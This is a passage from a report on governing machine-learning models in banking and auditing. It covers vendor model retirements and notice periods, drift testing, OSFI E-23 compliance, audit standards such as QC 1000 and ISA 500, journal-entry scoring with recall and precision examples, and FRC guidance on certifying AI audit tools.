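A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model sets its own retirement date for it. According to Microsoft's *Model retirements*, the company retired gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 31 March 2026 and automatically moved customers with standard deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI is keeping the same release on its own service until 14 January 2027. Microsoft's customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the tool then stops working on the retirement date. Turning them off is safer for a Canadian bank, because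 an automatic upgrade could put a model into use before anyone has validated it.

### Notice of change in the contract

A vendor can change its published policy on how much notice customers get before a model is retired. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy gave customers at least six months' notice for most models; the minimum is now two months. OpenAI currently sets a six-month minimum for generally available models, except where safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Yet on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its retirement list does not give a reason.

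A bank can ask for a longer period in its own contract, and for notice of changes to a release that stays in service. If the contract requires the supplier to announce only "material" changes, the supplier will judge materiality by its own tests, which probably do not include missed payments on joint accounts. The bank could instead ask for notice of any change to the parameters, the built-in instructions or the numerical precision at which the model runs.

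Even a well-written contract clause gives the bank only a warning or a claim for compensation. It does not keep the old model running. Suppliers also tend to reserve the right to act quickly in an emergency. Microsoft, for example, can retire a model with less notice if there is a security or compliance problem.

Contract negotiations with AI suppliers can also be slow. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 attributed the delays to differences in how well suppliers knew financial rules. In Canada, E-23 adds requirements to supplier contracts that privacy law and other OSFI guidelines had already made complicated, according to Barry Sookman's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*.

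### A private test set

Because notice may not come, the bank needs its own way to detect a change. It can keep 1,000 accounts with known facts and have the tool summarise them every week. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, and D is the share of requests for which the type changes. Suppose the summary tool either writes a summary or refers the account to staff because the records conflict. Both versions refer 50 of the 1,000 accounts, but 20 of the accounts that the old version referred now get a summary, and 20 others are now referred. Although the number of referrals is the same, D is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%, and the bank has 40 accounts to inspect.

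The researchers acknowledge that D misses any change in the content of an answer if its type stays the same. If both versions produce a summary but the new one leaves out a missed payment, D does not change. The bank therefore has to check the facts too. A program can do part of this by comparing each summary with the repayment ledger.

A weekly test can leave a change undetected for days. If the supplier changes the model on Monday and the test runs on Sunday, credit officers who request 400 summaries a day will have read 2,000 from the changed model by Friday. Researchers are working on cheaper tests that a bank could run more often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next words. At a temperature near 0, even a tiny change in the model can flip the answer to such a prompt,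 so a few short requests are enough to detect it, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods. The method becomes less sensitive as the temperature rises, so it will probably work less well where a supplier no longer lets customers set the temperature.

The saved accounts also go out of date. If they all come from before the bank launched its phone app, the test does not cover the app's customers, so *RADE* recommends adding fresh cases. The bank should keep the test set and the prompts on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and hosted evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so a bank that relied on them had to move both.

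### A replacement that works

The bank also needs a tested replacement. A model from a different supplier protects it against one company's outage or change of policy, but suppliers retire their models independently, so both models can be retired close together. For example, a bank that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept GPT-4.1 in reserve lost the first on 30 November 2026 and will lose the second 45 days later.

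Choosing the successor early is difficult too. Microsoft names the official replacement for a retiring model only 90 to 120 days before the retirement date, because a better one may appear before then. The bank can test a likely candidate sooner, but may have to repeat the tests if Microsoft names a different model.

If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw the bank's copy, but the bank has to pay for the hardware and the staff to run it. A cheaper fallback for the account summaries is a short program that lists missed payments from the ledger. It writes no prose, but credit officers could keep working with it while the validators test a new language model.

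Replacing a supplier is harder once its model is part of many processes. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected replacement to become harder as firms build AI agents into their core business. According to the Bank's minutes, members of its AI Consortium ran a small survey within their professional network, which suggested that firms have few alternatives for AI models and the computing power behind them.

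### Whether a small bank can comply

A small Canadian lender that uses a hosted language model for its account summaries might receive 60 days' notice of a model change. To show that each important error is rarer than 1%, it needs 299 clean summaries of accounts with missed payments, 299 of joint accounts and 299 of accounts chosen at random. If two people spend ten minutes each on every summary, grading takes about 300 person-hours, or nearly four weeks if both work full time. If the new model fails, the notice period of eight and a half weeks leaves about a week to improve the prompt and enough time for only one more round of grading.

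That is tight but possible. The lender could make it easier by checking for omissions automatically, or by using the summaries only to answer customers' questions, which would lower the model's risk rating and the amount of testing OSFI expects. For this kind of use, the supplier's published documents and the lender's own tests may well be enough.

The fraud service is a harder case. If its supplier retrains it every week and installs each version without notice, the lender cannot review a material change before it goes live. The lender can write its own criteria for a material change, as OSFI suggests for self-learning models, and use its nightly test payments to detect one, but by then the new version is already blocking customers' cards. Unless the supplier lets the lender test new versions first, the lender probably cannot comply. *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025),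 by the law firm Torys, warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the guideline implies they need.

OSFI still has good reasons for refusing concessions. A grace period would let banks use untested versions of the models they understand least, and a customer whose card stops working abroad is harmed just as much when an outside company built the model. An allowance for secretive suppliers would give banks a reason to buy models they could not explain instead of building ones they could, and would give suppliers less reason to share information. Without the allowance, every Canadian bank has to make the same demand of its suppliers. After firms objected to a proposed twelve-month preparation period, OSFI gave them until May 2027.

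This reasoning holds only if a bank has bargaining power. A specialist fraud company that sells mainly to banks will probably change its practices to keep them as customers. A global AI company doesn't need a small lender's business and can offer it the same standard terms as everyone else. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Small banks would gain most from such standards, because they would get terms that only the largest banks can now negotiate.

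## Machine-learning tools used by auditors

Auditors come across machine learning in three ways. An external auditor, who gives an independent opinion on a company's accounts, may use a machine-learning tool to search the company's records for errors and fraud. If the company is a bank, the external auditor may also have to examine the bank's own models, because predictions from its loan models can affect the losses in the accounts. The bank's internal audit department checks whether the bank follows its own rules on models.

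The banking standards cover the models a bank uses, but not a tool that an audit firm runs on the bank's ledger. Audit regulators have no equivalent of SR 11-7, so audit firms have to apply rules about quality, evidence and record-keeping that are not specific to machine learning.

### Quality, evidence and documentation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Many other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which cover individual audits, and International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which covers how a firm manages the quality of all its audits.

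| Standard | What it means for a tool | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1, quality management (international) | The firm obtains or develops suitable technology, maintains it and uses it appropriately | 15 December 2022 |
| QC 1000, quality control (US) | The firm's policies ensure that its technology has the capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability and security its audits need | 15 December 2026 |
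| ISA 500, audit evidence (international) | The auditor gathers enough suitable evidence and considers whether the information behind it is relevant and reliable | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009 |
| Amendments on technology-assisted analysis (US) | The auditor investigates the items that the tool picks out, and checks electronic records that reach the auditor through the client | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
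| ISA 230, documentation (international) | An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand the work | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009 |
| AS 1215, documentation (US) | Much the same as ISA 230, with records kept for seven years | 2004; latest amendments 15 December 2026 |

QC 1000 was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it and related changes to AS 1215 by a year (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*). In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 but kept the new date. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page.

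A tool can satisfy the quality standards and still produce poor evidence. For example, if an audit team loads a file that leaves out one subsidiary, even a tool that has worked well on hundreds of audits will provide no evidence about that subsidiary.

The PCAOB staff's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) explains that a firm may write one set of policies for a group of similar tools, such as those that use AI. The firm may not need to address all six characteristics in the table for every tool, because some may pose no relevant risk. Grouping tools by technology saves work, but the same policies could then cover both a tool that tidies up meeting notes and one that selects entries to test for fraud.

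The amendments on technology-assisted analysis come closest to describing what a machine-learning tool does, though they apply equally to a simple filter. An auditor who sets criteria for selecting items, such as a risk score above 0.9, has to consider whether those items reveal a misstatement, a weak control or a risk that the audit plan missed. Another provision covers electronic records that the client received from someone else, such as a file of bank statements. The auditor has to test whether the client altered them, or test the client's controls over them. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says the PCAOB's policy statement emphasises that this provision is principles-based and scalable (CAQ, 2025). For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the amendments first apply to the 2026 audits (CAQ, 2025).

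### Scoring a million journal entries

A journal entry records an amount in a company's accounts, such as the value of a sale. Auditors have to test journal entries because a manager can inflate profits with a few false ones.

Suppose a tool scores all 1,000,000 of a client's entries for the year and flags the most unusual 1%. Suppose also that 200 of the entries are wrong and nobody knows it.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
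|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 989,960 | 990,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of the wrong entries that the tool flags, and precision is the share of the flagged entries that are wrong:

recall = 160 ÷ 200 = 80%

precision = 160 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6%

The tool's precision is 1.6%, meaning that 1.6% of the entries it flags are wrong. Only 0.02% of all entries are wrong, so a flagged entry is 80 times as likely to be wrong as one chosen at random. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure because the tool classifies 99.0% of entries correctly, while a tool that flagged nothing would classify 99.98% correctly.

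Low precision means more entries to check, however. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 entries takes about 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the firm raises the cut-off so that the tool flags only 1,000 entries, the tool might catch 90 of the 200 errors. Precision rises to 9% and checking takes only 167 hours, but recall drops to 45%.

### The 990,000 entries that the tool did not flag

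Forty of the unflagged entries are wrong, or one in 24,750, compared with one in 5,000 for the whole ledger. If the tool performs this well on the client's data, the auditor can conclude that an unflagged entry is less likely to be wrong than an average one, and can do less work on the unflagged group. This does not show that every unflagged entry is correct, and scoring an entry is not the same as testing it.

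Whether the 40 errors matter depends on their size. Suppose the auditor considers $5 million the smallest misstatement that would influence investors. Forty errors of $2,000 each would total only $80,000, but a single invented sale of $6 million would make the accounts materially wrong.

In a real audit nobody knows how many entries are wrong, so the team cannot calculate recall from the client's ledger. Sampling the unflagged entries hardly helps. A random sample of 300 has about a 1.2% chance of including any of the 40 errors the tool missed. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged entries are wrong, but that could still be nearly 9,900 errors. Applying the 1.6% error rate among the flagged entries to the whole ledger of a million would give an estimate of 16,000 errors, which is far too high.

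The firm can estimate the tool's recall before release by planting errors in test ledgers. If the tool flags 160 of 200 planted errors, its true recall for errors of that kind is probably between 74% and 85%. Real fraud may look different from the planted errors, because a finance director who knows how the tool works can post a false sale for an ordinary amount, on a weekday, from a clerk's account.

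The auditor therefore needs other evidence about the unflagged entries, for instance by asking customers to confirm what they owe or by testing who can post entries. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, warns in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that a tool may cover an entire population while giving less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing would. The firm can still use such a tool if its audit method does not overstate how persuasive the results are.

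### The FRC's worked example

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published *AI in audit*, which gives an extended example of a journal-testing tool. A fictional firm audits a listed retailer and considers two designs. One uses statistical techniques to compare the entries in a ledger with one another and needs no training. The other is a neural network that learns from the client's current and past entries, then looks for entries that break the pattern. The FRC considers either design suitable.

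The firm wants the tool to show why it flagged an entry, so that the audit team can choose a relevant test. For the neural network, the firm adds explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. The Bank of England researchers' results on correlated inputs are a reason for caution here, because the time, author and description of an entry are often correlated.

Both designs look for entries that are unusual for the client, so they can miss an error that the client makes all the time. If a retailer records every shop repair as new equipment, neither design has anything unusual to find. The fictional firm therefore combines the model with fixed rules, including one that picks out combinations of accounts its technical staff consider unusual. It then has to decide how much weight to give each rule and the model's score, and how high the total must be before the team investigates.

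Some of the entries the tool flags have amounts that are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The team finds that these amounts are correct, so the ordinary-looking entries with the same description may be the suspicious ones. The team tests those too and finds that the descriptions are wrong but all the transactions are genuine.

The most useful step in the example is asking why the tool flagged certain entries, because the answer also tells the team something about the unflagged ones. A team that only confirmed that each flagged amount was correct would have stopped too early. The example does not estimate recall, so a firm that followed it exactly could still not know how much fraud its tool would miss.

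### How the largest firms certify their tools

Audit firms call the process of approving a tool "certification". The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the UK regulator, examined certification at the six largest UK firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. It covered tools that assess risk or gather evidence. The firms supplied most of the information in 2024, so their practices may have changed since.

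All six firms had a process for certifying tools before general use, and all tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. But some firms had no formal written policy, and some older tools had never gone through the formal process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification form, while the others put them in training material or guidance, where auditors might not look.

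None of the six firms formally measured the effect of its tools on audit quality. When they monitored the tools, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets. Usage figures would not show whether the teams found more misstatements, and a target might encourage a team to use a tool on an audit it does not suit.

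The effect of these tools on audit quality is hard to measure because an audit firm may never learn about a fraud it missed, whereas a bank learns within a year which of its borrowers defaulted. Comparing audits that used a tool with audits that did not would also be misleading if the firm used it mainly on clients with good records. With the clients' permission, a firm could instead compare the tool with the firm's older rules on past ledgers in which errors later came to light. There may be few such ledgers, but they would give better evidence than a count of users.

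The firms generally recertified a tool only when it changed. They mostly relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change was large enough to require recertification, though two firms made owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One firm recertified every tool at least every three years. The FRC supported this as a backstop for tools that seldom change, since the firm's audit methods may change even when the tools do not.

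The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make these changes as soon as possible, because audit teams were already using machine-learning tools. At the time, the firms used generative AI only to assist staff, such as through chatbots, and not to gather evidence.

### Client data and learning across clients

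An audit firm has access to the ledgers of thousands of companies, some of which compete with one another. A model trained on all these ledgers would be trained on far more examples of fraud than a model trained on one client's, which may contain no known fraud. But auditors must keep each client's information confidential, and a shared model could disclose it. For example, a language model trained on one supermarket's supplier contracts might reveal a confidential discount to a team auditing a rival.

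In the FRC example, the neural network is trained from scratch for each client and keeps nothing from earlier ones. This protects confidentiality, but it means that a fraud discovered at one client does not improve the tool for the next. The firm tests the network on a mixture of synthetic and real data, and gets permission from the companies whose real data it uses.

Auditors can pass on some of what they learn from a client's data without passing on the data itself. Suppose an audit team discovers that a client recorded large sales in late December and cancelled them in early January. The firm's technical staff could add a rule that flags any large sale cancelled within ten days of the year-end. The rule contains no client's figures, and any experienced auditor might have thought of it.

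The team should also receive a read-only copy of the client's data, so that nobody at the audit firm can alter the ledger, and store it where teams auditing competitors cannot open it. The client should not be able to choose which entries the tool receives, because the tool cannot flag entries that are left out. The team can check for missing entries by adding up the entries for each account and comparing the total with the change in the account's balance. If the sales account starts the year at zero and ends at $500 million, but the entries in the file add up to $488 million, the file is missing entries worth a net $12 million.

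### Retraining between interim and year-end work

Auditors often do part of their testing, called interim work, before the year ends. For a December year-end, a team might test January to September in October and the remaining months in the new year. If the firm updates its tool in between, the team will have used two versions on one set of accounts.

Suppose the old version flags 7,500 of the 750,000 entries from the first nine months. In January the team runs the new version on the same entries, and it flags 7,600. The old version had also flagged 6,900 of these, so 700 are newly flagged. The team should investigate the 700, because the new version scores them as risky. It should also keep its work on the 600 entries that the new version no longer flags, since any error it found there is still an error.

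The firm could avoid this by locking the old version until the audit ends. But in the FRC example, the audit software lets teams use only the latest approved version, so they can neither use an outdated version by mistake nor keep the one they started with. A reasonable compromise is to let a team finish with the version it used for interim work unless the firm withdrew that version because of a fault. In that case, the team has to consider whether the fault affected its interim results.

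Retraining a model on the client's data can make it miss false entries that have become common. The FRC's fictional firm stops its neural network from learning before using it on live audits, but each client still has its own fitted version. Suppose a manager starts posting a new kind of false entry in October and has posted 2,000 by December. A version trained on data up to September would probably flag them as unusual, but one trained on the full year might not, because there are so many. The team can run both versions on the last three months and investigate the differences.

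Central certification therefore covers how the tool learns, much as a bank's validators can approve a retraining procedure in advance. It does not show that the version fitted to a particular client works well, so the audit team has to judge that from the client's results.

### What an inspector needs years later

The regulator's inspectors may examine an audit long after the team has moved on. The FRC's 2025 guidance lets firms keep general information about a tool centrally and put only what is specific to the audit on the audit file. The table applies this to the journal-testing tool. The run dates, the full list of flagged entries and the conclusion about the unflagged ones are sensible additions that the guidance does not specifically call for.

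| Question | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool do? | Design, choice of model, training or test data, test results | Short description and its purpose on this audit |
| Which version did the team use? | Dates on which the firm approved and retired each version | Version number and date of each run |
| Did it suit the client? | Conditions for using the tool | The team's assessment against those conditions |
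| What went into it? | Data fields that the tool needs | The data used, checks that they were complete, settings and any prompts |
| What came out? | How to interpret the scores | The flagged entries and the tool's reasons for each |
| What did the team conclude? | Follow-up that the firm requires | Tests of the flagged entries, and the conclusion about the rest |

The FRC allows a team to leave the version number off the audit file if the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one. An inspector can then work out the version from the date of the run, as long as the file includes that date. If an outside supplier updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

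When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC leaves it to professional judgement whether to document every run or only the last. This is risky for journal testing because a team under pressure could raise the cut-off until the list of flagged entries was short enough to finish on time, and an inspector who saw only the last run would not know. The software could prevent this by automatically saving the settings and number of flagged entries from every run.

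In the United States, auditors must keep the audit file for seven years, but the amended QC 1000 reduces the period for keeping quality-control records from seven years to five, according to the PCAOB. An inspector in the sixth year could therefore find a file that refers to a certification record the firm has already deleted. A firm can avoid this by keeping the certification record for each version of a tool for as long as any audit file depends on it.

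### Generative and agentic tools

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic tools on 30 March 2026. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls the guidance the first from any audit regulator. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three groups: the tool's output may be poor, the auditor may misuse good output, or the firm's audit method may fall short of the standards even when the tool works and the auditor uses it correctly.

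Under the FRC's approach, a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. A language model certified for summarising board minutes would need further work before a team could use it to select contracts for testing. Audit firms usually cannot examine a language model's training data. The FRC does not treat this as a reason to reject the tool, but the firm may have to test the outputs more thoroughly. Reasons to recertify a tool include a change that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, and the passage of time.

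In the FRC's first example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor still has to read the minutes, which removes much of the time saving, but the summary may help the auditor find the most relevant passages or notice a theme that runs through several meetings. The fictional firm considered a more complex tool that might have made it unnecessary to read the minutes in full, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

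In an example about revenue, auditors review less of the tool's output. A language model searches every sales contract for signs of risk, such as refunds or payments that depend on a later event. A separate program turns these signs into a score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks the model's output for each contract, so the firm depends heavily on testing the tool before release. Auditors must also stay alert to signs of unexpected risk in the contracts the tool did not select.

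The FRC argues that a firm may accept a greater chance of poor output if the audit as a whole is still less likely to miss a material error than with other methods. Suppose 10 of 2,000 contracts contain the same misleading clause, and the auditor has time to test 60. A random sample of 60 has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten. If a tool has a 70% chance of recognising the clause and then ranks those contracts among the riskiest 60, the auditor is much more likely to find the clause, even though the tool would miss all ten 30% of the time. The argument is sound, but it depends on the 70% figure, which the firm has to measure on contracts like the client's.

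The PCAOB has not issued comparable guidance. Its plans for 2026 included a research project on how it might need to respond to auditors' and companies' growing use of technology, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that the board had received dozens of comment letters about its agenda, with AI among the most urgent subjects. For now, American firms have to work out for themselves how to apply QC 1000 and the evidence standards to these tools. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, which sets US standards for auditing private companies, is also considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

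### One tool on thousands of audits

An audit firm may certify a journal-testing tool once and use it on 3,000 audits, so a fault in the tool can affect more organisations than a fault in a bank's loan model, which harms one bank and its customers. Suppose an update makes the tool skip entries posted by automated accounts in one brand of accounting software, and 600 of the 3,000 clients use that brand. Within a few months, 600 teams could sign audit reports that rely on searches that skipped those entries.

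Wide use of the tool also gives the firm more chances to discover the fault. If each of the 600 teams had an independent 2% chance of noticing the missing entries, at least one would almost certainly notice. But the teams may all assume that the central staff have checked the tool, and a team that notices the problem may work around it without reporting it. The firm needs to make faults easy to report and be able to find every audit that used the faulty version. In the United States, the amended QC 1000 requires a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit to look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A deficiency caused by skipped entries could well meet that test.

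The people on each audit remain responsible for their work even when a tool has been certified centrally. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* points out that in the UK, the firm and the partner in charge of the audit keep full responsibility for its quality. The partner can rely on the firm's general tests of the tool but still has to judge whether the client's data were complete and whether the flagged entries make sense.

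Independent challenge is weaker at audit firms than at banks. According to the FRC's review, audit firms' methodology teams were normally involved early in a tool's design and also took part in certifying it. Their knowledge of the auditing standards is useful, but a bank's validators would not be allowed to approve a design they had helped create. Most of the firms also applied the same certification process to every centrally certified tool regardless of its risk, whereas banks use risk tiers. An audit firm could adopt independent validation and risk tiers without waiting for a regulator to require them.

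### Auditing a client's model

The external auditor examines the bank's loan model to judge whether the accounts are materially wrong. The bank's validators check more than this, because a model can produce a reasonable total for the accounts and still treat renters badly.

International and American standards on accounting estimates give the auditor three main approaches, to use alone or in combination: test how the bank made its estimate, develop an independent one, or look at what happened after the year-end. The bank's allowance in the earlier example was $19.2 million, based on a default rate of 4.0%. If the auditor considers any default rate from 3.8% to 4.4% reasonable, the allowance should be between $18.2 million and $21.1 million, so the bank's figure is acceptable. An allowance of $16.8 million, based on a 3.5% default rate, would be at least $1.4 million too low.

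The auditor also has to check that the model suits the accounting rules, because a model that the validators approved for lending might not. Under international rules, the loan model's 12-month estimate is enough for loans whose risk has not increased significantly since the bank made them. American rules require an allowance for losses over the whole life of each loan, so a US bank would have to extend the estimate.

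Monthly retraining creates an opportunity for bias. If the November version predicts a 4.3% default rate and the December version 4.0%, the choice between them changes the allowance by $1.4 million. The auditor should ask whether the bank decided which version to use before it saw the results. The year-end allowance depends on the version the bank chose, but an auditor who relies on the bank's controls over model changes needs those controls to have worked throughout the year.

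The auditor can use the bank's validation report to identify possible faults, but has to judge whether its tests are relevant to the allowance. Inspectors regularly look at these estimates. The FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* (2025) has separate headings for expected credit losses and journal testing.

### Internal audit and model risk management

If a bank retrains 40 models every month, its internal auditors might choose 25 of the year's 480 retrainings and check that each new version passed its tests before it went into use. The sample should include some retrainings that failed, to confirm that the previous version stayed in place. Auditors can also trace a lending decision back to the model version used and look for its approval, which might reveal a model missing from the inventory.

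Internal auditors should also check what happened after validation. If validators reported 30 weaknesses and the model owners have missed the deadline for fixing 12, the bank's models are still faulty, even if the validation reports are excellent. Internal audit can report the missed deadlines to the board's audit committee, which has the authority to demand an explanation from the lending business.

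Internal auditors may want their own journal-scoring tool. Unlike the external auditor's tool, it would belong to the bank, so under the British principles or Canada's guideline it would probably count as one of the bank's models, with an inventory entry and a risk tier. Internal audit would then own a model within the framework it is supposed to check, so the bank should have someone outside the department review how internal audit manages that model.
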